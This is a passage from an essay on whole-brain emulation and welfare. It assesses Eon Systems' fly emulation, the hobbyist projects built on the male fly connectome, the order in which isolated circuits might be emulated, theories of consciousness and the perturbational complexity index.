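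The model's failures were also informative. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model missed this because inhibition has no effect on a neuron that is already silent. It also missed the role of Usnea, a cell type that appears to act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

One of the assumptions, that glutamate is inhibitory, matters directly for welfare. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and when Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. In a richer model, a similar wrong guess about a transmitter could make a harmless stimulus unpleasant.

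### What the accuracy figures measure

Eon Systems used this model for its digital fly. In its launch text, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company says the model predicted motor behaviour at "95% accuracy" but does not state what that measures. Shiu and colleagues report 91 per cent for all their tests and 84 per cent for a subset. The 95 per cent most likely comes from one experiment, in which they activated 106 cell types in living flies and watched for proboscis movement.

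| Figure | Predictions it covers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Whether activating a cell type extends the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| 91% | All predictions tested in living flies | About 150 of 164 |
| 84% | All except the 106 above | About 49 of 58 |

The highest figure is the least impressive because only 14 of the 106 cell types made living flies extend the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87 per cent. The fly model did well to find 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. The 84 per cent figure is a better guide to how it performs on varied questions.

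The figures mostly count yes-or-no answers about two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming the antennae, and none of them measures how closely the model resembles a fly. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

### Eon's virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems showed the brain model steering a virtual fly towards food, stopping to groom when dust built up, and then eating. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a closed loop that synchronizes brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Dust, for example, activates the touch neurons of the antennae. The brain model then updates, and the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves,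 and this changes what the fly senses next.

The body came from NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints, and its controllers had already been trained to imitate a fly's walk, so the brain model doesn't work out how to move the legs. Eon compares the model's descending neurons to a steering wheel and pedals, which determine where a car goes without anyone having to simulate the engine.

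Eon was frank about what was missing:

- The neurons are simplified and their transmitters inferred.
- Hormones, plasticity, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely absent.
- The fly has few senses and few behaviours, and activity in its visual system is "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.
- Engineers chose by hand how strongly a stimulus drives the brain and how strongly the brain drives the body.
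- A handful of descending neurons stand in for more than a thousand.
- Steps of 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Eon concluded that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. These statements are much more careful than those made at the launch.

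### Why lifelike movement is weak evidence

*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that the body was hiding the brain model's faults, because a body that can already balance and walk will turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a step. The surroundings may also have hidden faults. If there is dust to remove, then a trail to follow, then food to eat, there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, which leaves the brain model few actions to select between.

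*The digital sphinx*, by Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington, tested this objection. They connected a network with the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and kept the worm network fixed. Trainable layers carried signals from the body into the worm network and from the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. The team trained these layers by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a target, here the walk of a real fly. The virtual fly walked, even though the worm network came from an animal without legs.

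The result matters because evidence supports a hypothesis only if that evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a faithful brain model with trained legs would walk convincingly 95 times in 100, and an unfaithful one 90 times in 100. Seeing the fly walk would then multiply the odds that its brain is faithful by 95/90, or about 1.06. Someone who had put the probability that the brain is faithful at 50 per cent should raise it to about 51 per cent.

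The experiment has gaps. The reviewers, whose reports appeared in the journal eLife, asked for versions with a shuffled or random network, which the team had predicted would walk equally well but had not tried. They also noted that worms crawl by rhythmic bending and that walking is rhythmic, so the training may have found a useful rhythm in the worm's wiring. A behaviour such as navigating by sight might be much harder to produce with the wrong brain. And because Eon had published neither a paper nor code, Brunton and colleagues had to test a method they designed themselves. They showed that a convincing walk does not require a fly's brain, which leaves open whether Eon's brain model contributes anything.

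Eon's fly also has circuits that control when it eats and grooms, which Shiu and colleagues had already tested in living flies. But the evidence for these circuits comes from those tests, and adding a body that walks well does not strengthen it.

Better evidence comes from disturbing the model in ways that nobody used to tune it. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, the taste of sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the wiring was correct. This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because they had set its one free parameter using that same response. The unexpected predictions about taste and touch neurons are more persuasive. Carboncopies would also require the activity inside the model to match the activity inside a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular.

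A model's movement may become more informative as biologists learn how flies walk. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes two candidate circuits for generating the rhythm of walking. A map published in Nature in June 2026 adds the links between the nervous system and the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. If a model of those circuits moved the legs without any training, a good walk would be much less likely to be an accident.

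Trained bodies also create a welfare problem. Abnormal activity, such as the equivalent of a seizure, could be one of the few outward signs that an emulation is in trouble, and a controller that turns bad signals into normal walking would hide it. Teams should therefore monitor the brain model's activity directly. Clumsy movement isn't reassuring either, because a faithful brain model could be attached to a body it cannot control.

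### The male fly in hobbyists' games

On 3 September 2026, the journal Cell published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), which maps the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Unlike earlier maps, it joins the brain to the nerve cord through an intact neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map took 44 years of human labour. The HHMI Janelia research campus hosts the data, which anyone can download and reuse.

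Hobbyists were using the map within two days of its release. Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) reports that on 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, showed it driving a fly in Minecraft. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version that played Doom on 6 September and another that played Super Mario 64 a day later. The developer of the Super Mario 64 version had an AI model write all the code. Within two weeks other people had digital flies parking cars, carving kebabs and trading cryptocurrency.

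These projects required very little equipment. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a Minecraft add-on that uses the same kind of neuron as Shiu and colleagues and compresses the wiring to about 23 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The add-on includes 176,422 neurons, nearly 10,000 more than the published map, which suggests that such projects can follow their source only loosely.

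Most of the demonstrations did less than they appeared to. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code where he could find it, and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained heavily on one song and made little use of what it saw. Some hobbyists were open about such shortcuts. The maker of *A real fly brain*, which runs in a web browser and uses older fly maps, explains that the stepping legs do not move the fly along. With the shortcut switched off, the fly turns on the spot and goes almost nowhere.

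Some members of the public worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is probably right about these simulations, although nobody can prove it. They use generic neurons, so Sandberg's rule that an emulation may have the mental properties of the original applies only weakly to them, even if flies are sentient.

### What the fly projects mean for the order of work

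Hobbyists ran simulations of the male fly's wiring without asking anyone, so review could reach them only if it took place before such data were released. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, a 2025 preprint, had described the map almost eleven months earlier, so there was time for review in this case.

The September projects also show that software is easier to transfer from one brain to another than validation is. Programmers moved a neuron rule from the female fly's brain to the male's in days, but repeating Shiu and colleagues' tests on a new model takes specially bred flies, lasers and months of work. A planner should expect later projects to acquire software much faster than evidence that it works, and should not treat the fly step as finished just because a digital fly can walk.

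Learning is the largest piece still missing. The 2008 roadmap's test for an invertebrate emulation was whether a trained response survives the copying. A model with fixed connections cannot store a new memory, so it also cannot meet the pain criterion based on whether an animal learns about harm. Adding plasticity will make the model more like a real fly and remove one reason to think it feels nothing, even though the species, the scan and the number of neurons will be the same.

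An order that lists only animals would miss the addition of learning to a fly model. Planners should treat that addition as a separate step, with its own justification and limit on copies, and do the same for internal states such as hunger and arousal. Hobbyists are already trying to add learning. In the Doom project, damage in the game stimulates two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. In living flies, neurons of that type carry the punishment signal that teaches the animal to avoid a smell paired with electric shocks.

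## Emulating isolated circuits before whole brains

Sandberg and Bostrom propose starting with a partial emulation, which copies only one part of a nervous system. They suggest a retina, an invertebrate ganglion (a cluster of neurons that acts as a local control centre), or a circuit from V1, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They require the data to come from a scanned brain rather than from species averages, because the aim is to show that a scan can become a working copy. The best-known model of a piece of cortex does not meet that requirement. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex, but it used measurements from many rats to build the model.

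The welfare argument for starting with small animals also applies to isolated circuits, if the circuit feels nothing and what researchers learn from emulating it still holds when it is part of a brain.

### What each circuit can test

A team can check a partial emulation in four ways. It can compare the reconstructed wiring with an independent tracing, compare the model's firing with recordings, see whether the model responds to a stimulus as the tissue did, or look for a memory that the tissue stored before the scan. Checking the wiring doesn't require running the model, so it carries no welfare risk.

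| Circuit | Connectivity | Firing statistics | Response to a stimulus | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Yes | Yes | Yes, using natural light | Hardly any to find |
| Invertebrate ganglion | Yes | Yes | Yes, by stimulating its nerves | Yes, in some species |
| Cortical column | Only inside the block | Yes, but they depend on missing inputs | Only with recorded or invented inputs | Hard to locate |
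| Brain slice | Partly, because cutting severs fibres | Only those of a slice | Yes, by electrical stimulation | Yes, as strengthened synapses |

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the retina especially promising because its geometry is accessible, it is not excessively complex, researchers already understand it fairly well, and many of them would use the results. A mammal's retina also receives almost no signals from the brain, so a retina in a dish still gets nearly all its normal input, which is light. Experimenters can show it films, record its output, and then scan the same tissue. In 2011 Kevin Briggman, Moritz Helmstaedter and Winfried Denk did this on a small scale with a mouse retina. They recorded which direction of movement each output cell responded to most strongly, and then found lopsided wiring in the microscope images that helped explain these responses.

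Sandberg and Bostrom were warier of the hippocampus and of cortical columns, the narrow blocks that span the cortex's full depth. Researchers would welcome better data on both, but they know too little about these circuits' inputs, outputs and function to judge whether an emulation is working. The data have since improved. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, after recording roughly 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films. Modellers can therefore compare an emulation's responses with the recorded ones, but many fibres in the cube come from neurons outside it that nobody recorded.

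Some ganglia have very few neurons, and researchers can often identify the same neurons in every animal. The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, which moves the stomach, has about 30. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of its main circuit with different parameters, and more than 400,000 produced a realistic rhythm. Matching a circuit's firing statistics is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, because most of its parameters could still be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often leave a model's parameters undetermined, so researchers also need to disturb neurons and measure the effects.

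A slice of hippocampus is a good place to test whether a scan can capture a memory in mammalian tissue, and the test doesn't require any animal to learn about pain. Neuroscientists can stimulate one bundle of fibres until its synapses strengthen, which is probably one way that brains store memories, and leave a second bundle alone. They then scan the slice and give the images to modellers who don't know which bundle was stimulated. If the resulting model responds more strongly to the strengthened bundle, the scan has captured the change.

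### The simplest set of neurons

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, gathered about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire. One group proposed to find the simplest set of neurons that would be useful to emulate. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the candidates were an artificial network in software, a set of cells, a slice, or the smallest suitable organism. The group would upload the chosen system, check that the copy had kept a memory, measure the emulation's quality, fix any problems, and then move to a more complex system. The proposal came second in the participants' vote and won $2,000 towards a full specification. Its backers expected to need between $550,000 and just under $1 million, plus building costs if they worked without a partner laboratory. They thought a proof of concept might take a year.

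Besides costing less, starting in software lets researchers check a reconstruction against a complete record of the original, which they don't have for any living tissue. Engineers who build an artificial network know every connection and parameter in it. They can make a fake scan that omits whatever a microscope would miss, give it to a second team, and compare that team's reconstruction with the original. A network designed for this purpose also need not resemble anything that feels. At the workshop, Randal Koene of Carboncopies also recommended starting with simulations in silicon and stressed the need to stop errors from accumulating.

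The group promised to consider ethics, but it planned to scale up by complexity, which is a poor guide to suffering. The smallest organism is still a whole animal that detects and avoids harm, while a slice of hippocampus can do neither, even though it may have far more neurons. Ganglia are not automatically safe, though. In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge found that headless cockroaches could learn to keep a leg raised to avoid electric shocks. As with the hungry worms, either the ganglion deserves some concern or the behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems.

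### Which circuits could feel

Theories of consciousness differ on whether isolated circuits can be conscious, and none is generally accepted. Suppose software can feel, and a team emulates a small piece of visual cortex, first alone and then with the part of the thalamus that relays signals to it from the eyes. Later the team emulates a whole cortex and thalamus.

Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with the sharing of information across the brain. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* explains that long-range fibres between cortical areas do this sharing, and that no single area is essential. Under this theory, an isolated piece of visual cortex would not be conscious, even with its thalamus, because it has no distant areas to share information with. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) explains that the theory requires frontal and parietal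 circuits in some form. A whole cortex with its thalamus would contain these circuits, so it would be a serious candidate for consciousness.

Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, divides vision into two stages. Signals first sweep forward through the visual areas without producing any experience. Conscious seeing begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* describes some of the evidence for this. When a second image follows the first after about 40 milliseconds, the first still causes a forward sweep, but the viewer does not see it, apparently because the second image's sweep suppresses the feedback.

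According to *The nature of blindsight*, conscious vision depends on feedback from higher visual areas to V1, which implies that V1 alone would see nothing. But *A Deeper Look* makes the broader claim that any system is conscious if it feeds information from later stages back to earlier ones. V1 joined to its thalamus would then qualify, because the cortex sends signals back to the thalamus. V1 alone might qualify too, since its own layers form loops, and even the retina has some feedback. Lamme (2020) offers a way to choose between these readings in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, where he argues that conscious seeing depends on perceptual organisation, such as separating a figure from its background. A circuit that detects edges but cannot do this would probably not see consciously.

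Some researchers deny that visual experience requires feedback from higher areas. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* argues that the forward sweep through one layer of V1 reflects visual experience. If so, it is harder to rule out experience in an isolated V1 that receives realistic input.

Under integrated information theory, isolated living tissue is conscious to the degree that its integrated information (Φ) is high, and isolating tissue can create a new subject. According to *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, Koch and Tononi hold that only local maxima of integrated information are conscious. A piece of visual cortex in a waking brain belongs to a larger maximum and has no experience of its own, but it could become a maximum itself if a surgeon cut it off. Joining it to a thalamus might then raise Φ or leave it almost unchanged, and nobody can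 calculate Φ for networks of this size. For an emulation on a conventional computer, the order in which circuits are joined doesn't matter under the theory.

Midbrain accounts, which the neuroscientist Björn Merker has championed, hold that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex. Supporters point to children with hydranencephaly, who lack most of their cortex but still appear conscious, as *Network analysis of the human structural connectome including the brainstem* reports. The little cortex these children retain weakens this evidence. *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* adds that animals without a cortex can still learn a little, whereas damage to the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, abolishes awareness. If these accounts are right, visual cortex feels nothing with or without its thalamus, and even a whole cortex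 with its thalamus may feel nothing. An emulated midbrain could feel on its own, although it would be much smaller than an emulation of the whole cortex and thalamus. Its experiences could be bad, because the periaqueductal grey also helps to control responses to pain and threat.

A system can be conscious without suffering. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen ask in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* whether an isolated system would have the sense of owning its experiences, which they say suffering seems to require. A conscious patch of visual cortex might see shapes without suffering. Circuits that process harm therefore deserve more caution than circuits that process images, even if the two are equally likely to be conscious.

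### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that the senses do not shape and that cannot affect behaviour. They argue from less complete disconnections. People who lose their sight can still have visual dreams, and completely paralysed patients can be conscious. The anaesthetic ketamine can cut a patient off from the senses and from movement while causing vivid experiences. Some people with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can mimic brain death, later recall being conscious while completely paralysed. If awareness survives these temporary disconnections, it might also survive a permanent one, after which nobody could report it.

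The argument shows that such islands are possible, but it provides little evidence about small circuits, because the people in these examples kept their cortex, thalamus and brainstem. Some philosophers deny that such islands are possible, because they think consciousness partly consists of interaction with a body and an environment.

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, provides a more direct test. Surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) studied ten children who had undergone disconnection surgery. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large region at the back of one disconnected. The team analysed waking scalp recordings from 19 electrodes, made up to a year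 before surgery and 7 to 35 months after. Each recording included at least three minutes without epileptic activity or other interference.

Colombo and colleagues measured the power of slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 hertz, and a quantity called the spectral exponent. If P(f) is the power of the signal at frequency f, the exponent is the slope β of the straight line that best fits

log P(f) = c + β log f

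With an exponent of −2, for example, power at 10 hertz is a hundredth of power at 1 hertz, and with −3 it is a thousandth. More negative exponents occur in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

After surgery, slow-wave power rose and the exponent fell in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Neither changed significantly on the connected side. The team then compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had napped in a clinic. The connected side's exponents resembled those of wakefulness, while the disconnected cortex's fell between those of N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Unlike the cortex of sleeping children, the disconnected cortex produced no spindles, which are bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer.

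Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness is absent or reduced in the disconnected cortex, but they give several reasons for caution. In the studies they cite, people woken from non-REM sleep reported dreams 12 to 45 per cent of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. The disconnected tissue was diseased, and its exponent was already somewhat low before surgery. Scalp electrodes can miss a small region that is still active.

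Functional MRI scans are less reassuring. For *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026), Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy controls. In eight of the patients, lesions had spared enough of the isolated hemisphere for the team to analyse it. Activity still rose and fell together across its default-mode network, a set of regions involved in remembering and daydreaming, but the network's negative correlations with other regions were weaker than in controls. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues had earlier inferred reduced consciousness in the isolated hemisphere in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020).

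Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that the default-mode network can also persist in coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep, so their own recordings are the better evidence. Both teams suggest testing the isolated cortex with the perturbational complexity index, which scores how the brain responds to a pulse.

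Smaller pieces of cortex are even less active. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments in which Igor Timofeev's team disconnected slabs of living cortex from the rest of the brain. A 10 by 6 millimetre slab produced isolated bursts every 10 to 33 seconds, while a 30 by 20 millimetre slab produced slow waves about once a second.

### Why living tissue is a limited guide

This evidence is less comforting for emulations than for patients. Isolated living cortex probably falls into a sleep-like state because it has lost the signals from the thalamus and brainstem that keep it aroused. Modellers will usually want a circuit to behave as it did in the waking animal, so they will replace those signals with a steady current or make the neurons more excitable. In the Blue Brain model, changing the calcium concentration was enough to shift the circuit between synchronised and irregular activity.

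Such a substitute could restore consciousness if the lost signals only put the cortex into a state that generates it. Bayne and colleagues compare this to lightning starting a forest fire that a burning cigarette could also have started. But activity below the cortex may be part of the physical basis of consciousness, and stimulating the cortex would not replace that activity. Nobody knows which is right, so a team that wakes an isolated cortex can't rely on the hemispherotomy results.

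Replaying recorded inputs creates a similar difficulty, because making a circuit's activity more normal improves the test of the emulation but weakens the case that the circuit feels nothing. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* describes a thought experiment in which a device makes disconnected neurons fire exactly as they did in a conscious person. Without added assumptions, several theories imply that the person's experience would continue even if the neurons were far apart. Few planners will accept that conclusion, but it shows that cutting connections does not rule out experience on every theory.

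An emulated circuit also comes from a brain that has already developed. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* argues that a brain that developed normally may keep a capacity for consciousness without current sensory input, and is therefore more likely to be conscious than a brain organoid, a cluster of neurons grown from stem cells.

Measures of consciousness developed in patients may not transfer either. Cecconi and colleagues note that a body temperature of 40°C is a sign of illness in a woman but normal in a bird, and they doubt that thresholds from whole human brains apply to isolated tissue. Bayne, Seth and Massimini reply in *From Complexity to Consciousness* that isolated tissue at least consists of neurons, so there is no need to worry about whether the material matters, but this argument doesn't apply to software.

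In *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"*, Neuroskeptic describes the legal scholar Henry Greely's worry that isolated brain tissue has no body with which to show distress. An emulated circuit also has no body, and although programmers can inspect every neuron in it, they don't yet know which patterns of activity would indicate distress.

### When good parts make a bad whole

A circuit can behave differently without its normal inputs. When experimenters cut the nerve that carries modulating signals to the stomatogastric ganglion, the ganglion's rhythm slows or stops, though it may recover over the following days as the neurons adjust. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended emulating the visual thalamus and then the visual cortex after the retina, because each would receive relatively well-defined inputs from the stage before. But the retina supplies only around a tenth of the synapses on the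 thalamic cells that relay vision, and the rest come from the cortex, the brainstem and neighbouring neurons.

Researchers may also omit signals that bypass synapses from a partial emulation without noticing. At the Foresight workshop, Barry Bentley reported that in *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1 per cent of the neuron pairs whose activity is correlated.

The fairest comparison for an isolated emulated circuit is a living circuit that has lost the same inputs. An emulated thalamus without a cortex should match the thalamus of a mouse whose cortex has been temporarily silenced, not that of an intact mouse. This comparison requires additional experiments on live animals, which planners should count as a drawback.

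Even accurate parts can fail when a team connects them. Suppose the cortex receives an outside input I and excites the thalamus with strength a, and the thalamus excites the cortex with strength b. In a simple linear model, cortical activity r settles where

r = I + abr, so r = I / (1 − ab)

If ab is 0.9, activity settles at 10 times the input. Suppose both connections in the emulation are 5 per cent too strong, an error that tests of the separate parts might miss. Then ab is about 0.992, and activity settles at about 129 times the input. With errors of 5.5 per cent, ab exceeds 1 and activity grows without limit. Inhibition restrains such loops in real brains, but epilepsy shows that this restraint can fail. Seizure-like faults are therefore a particular danger just after a team joins two parts that each worked well alone.

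### An order for joining the parts

Joining parts of a brain can also restore a capacity to feel that was lost when they were isolated. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* limits its argument to organoids that combine several brain regions. *‘Consciousnessoids’* suggests attaching pain sensors to tissue that can drive movement, to see whether strong heat triggers a response. An emulation team should leave such combinations until last.

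For a mouse, a cautious team could proceed as follows:

1. Reconstruct an artificial network with known parameters, and then emulate a retina.
2. Join the retina to the visual thalamus, using recordings in place of feedback from the cortex.
3. Emulate a piece of V1 separately, first in its sleep-like state and then with recorded input from the thalamus.
4. Connect V1 and the thalamus in both directions. The broad version of recurrent processing theory now clearly applies, and runaway activity becomes a danger.
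5. Add the higher visual areas. The narrower version of the theory now applies too, although any experience would probably be visual and might not be unpleasant.
6. Add the rest of the cortex except the regions most involved in the unpleasantness of pain, such as the anterior cingulate cortex. The emulation may now have a global workspace.
7. Add the brainstem's arousal systems and most of the midbrain, but not the periaqueductal grey. Midbrain accounts now give reason for concern as well.
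8. Add the remaining pain and fear circuits, and finally a body that can send signals of injury.

Supporters of midbrain accounts would worry little before step 7, while supporters of cortical theories would start worrying at step 4, 5 or 6. Both can accept the order because the circuits most likely to make an experience bad come last. The earlier steps could still cause suffering, because nobody has a complete list of the circuits that produce it, and a brain with missing parts could be distressed in ways that a normal mouse never is.

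Many projects can also stop early. A team that wants to know how the visual system detects movement may not need to go beyond step 5, whereas one that wants to test painkillers will need step 8. The second team has to justify a much greater welfare risk, even if both teams use the same scan of a mouse brain.

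## Using small-animal emulations to test measures of consciousness

A team joining the parts of a mouse brain in this order would want to know when the assembled parts had become conscious, but there is no accepted test for this. Researchers could start developing one on emulated worms and flies, which probably feel little or nothing, and learn which measures work on software and how they fail. They would then have years of practice before anyone ran a human emulation.

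*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) recommends nearly the opposite order, starting with difficult human cases, such as infants and brain-injured patients, and only then moving to animals, organoids and AI. This makes sense because calibrating a test requires cases where the answer is already known, and only people can say afterwards whether they were conscious. The two orders are compatible if they serve different purposes. Researchers need human subjects to show that a measure tracks consciousness, but they can use emulated flies to check whether the measure still works when applied to software instead of tissue.

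### What an emulation allows that an animal does not

Researchers can read every variable in an emulation at every moment, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. A team can compute a measure of consciousness from all the emulated neurons, then from only the places an electrode would reach, and see how much the electrodes miss.

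A team can also save the emulation's state and replay the same moment a thousand times, changing one thing each time. This is impossible with a living fly, which never returns to exactly the same state. The team can reverse lesions in an emulation too. Geneticists can silence some cell types in living flies and switch them back on, but a programmer can do this to any set of neurons in an emulation, or to a single type of ion channel.

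An emulation, unlike an organoid or a chatbot, can also be compared with the living animal it copies. Scanning kills the animal, so the team has to test it beforehand or test its close relatives instead. If the emulation and the original score differently, either the model is missing something or the team is computing the measure incorrectly.

### How the perturbational complexity index works

The best-tested measure that doesn't rely on behaviour is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They reasoned that in a conscious brain many areas affect one another, yet each responds in its own way. A pulse delivered to such a brain should therefore produce a response that is both widespread and varied. They compute the index in four steps:

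1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, and 60 electrodes on the scalp record the next 300 milliseconds. The experimenters repeat this 150 times or more and average the results.
2. Software estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals and tests which of them responded significantly. This yields a grid with a row for each part and a column for each moment, containing a 1 wherever there was a significant response and a 0 elsewhere.
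3. A compression algorithm called Lempel–Ziv reads through the grid and counts the distinct patterns in it.
4. The team divides this count by roughly what a random grid with the same share of 1s would give.

If the grid has L cells, a share p of them are 1s, and the algorithm counts c patterns, then

PCI = c log₂L / (L·H),  where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a grid has 3,000 rows and 300 columns, and a tenth of its cells are 1s. About 11,700 distinct patterns would give a PCI of 0.55, the average for awake people, and about 6,600 would give 0.31, the highest value Casali and colleagues found in anyone unconscious.

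The PCI can be low because the response to a pulse is brief and local, or because it spreads widely but is much the same everywhere. In one sleeping volunteer, a weak pulse caused a brief response near the coil, giving a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, but the areas responded so similarly that the grid compressed well and the PCI was only 0.23. The same volunteer scored 0.51 when awake.

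A higher score doesn't always mean more consciousness, though. As *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* points out, a completely random system would score 1, well above any waking person. Averaging across pulses prevents this in people, because the noise differs between pulses and cancels out.

To get a PCI score comparable with an animal's, an emulation team should average over many starting states. Since the team can repeat a run exactly, it may be tempted to skip the averaging, run the emulation twice from the same saved state, once with a pulse and once without, and count every difference as a response. But small disturbances spread quickly in brains. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. The two runs would soon differ almost everywhere in a random-looking way, and the PCI could rise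 towards 1 even if the emulation were in a state nothing like wakefulness.

### How well it works in people

Casali and colleagues tested the index on 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries.

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep non-REM sleep or anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in: conscious but almost completely paralysed | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
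| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

The waking and unconscious ranges do not overlap, and the result did not depend on where in the cortex the pulse went. Casarotto and colleagues (2016) checked the index on 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, and a cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups perfectly. Simone Sarasso and colleagues (2015) had earlier tested volunteers on ketamine, who did not respond to anything. Their PCI stayed high, and they later described vivid dreams. This is some of the best evidence that the index tracks experience and not just responsiveness.

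Strong slow waves can make the spectral exponent misleading, but they are less of a problem for PCI. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, PCI's sensitivity does not depend on the background pattern of brain activity.

The index is harder to interpret in patients who cannot report anything. Casarotto and colleagues found high scores in 9 of 43 unresponsive patients. In a smaller independent study, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff, but so did 4 of 11 who seemed to be in a vegetative state. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that unresponsive patients with high scores may be able to have experiences they cannot express. They could be right, since brain scans have shown that a few unresponsive patients follow spoken instructions, but the high scores could also be false positives.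 A high score from an emulated brain will be even harder to interpret.

### Rodents, flies and computer models

Several teams have applied a later version of the index to rodents. This version works directly on the recorded signals, without estimating which part of the cortex produced them, so its scores are on a different scale and the 0.31 cutoff doesn't apply. In 2021 Alessandro Arena and colleagues stimulated the cortex of rats through implanted electrodes and found that responses became much simpler under the anesthetics propofol and sevoflurane. In 2023 Matias Cavelli and colleagues reported that scores in rats and mice were lower in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness or REM sleep, as they are in people. Low scores were associated with a brief period after the pulse when cortical neurons stopped firing and so stopped affecting one another.

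Studies of flies have used related measures that need no pulse. In 2021 Angus Leung and colleagues analysed recordings from 13 flies and found that a measure based on integrated information fell under the anaesthetic isoflurane. A year earlier, Roberto Muñoz and colleagues had shown that even the signal from a single recording site became simpler under isoflurane. If one site is enough to tell waking from anaesthesia, the fall in the measure may reflect sluggish neurons more than lost experience.

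Two other results are reasons not to treat a high PCI as proof of consciousness. In 2018 Mattia D'Andola and colleagues tested slices of ferret cortex in a dish. The slices normally produced slow waves and responded simply to a pulse, but their responses became more complex when the team added chemicals that imitate the brain's arousal signals. In 2023 Jennifer Goldman and colleagues built a model of the human brain from equations for the average activity of each region, without individual neurons. Its PCI was higher in its wake-like state than in its sleep-like state. The model reproduced the effect that makes PCI useful in people while leaving out almost everything in the brain, and few people think that its equations have experiences.

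### Behaviour and lists of features

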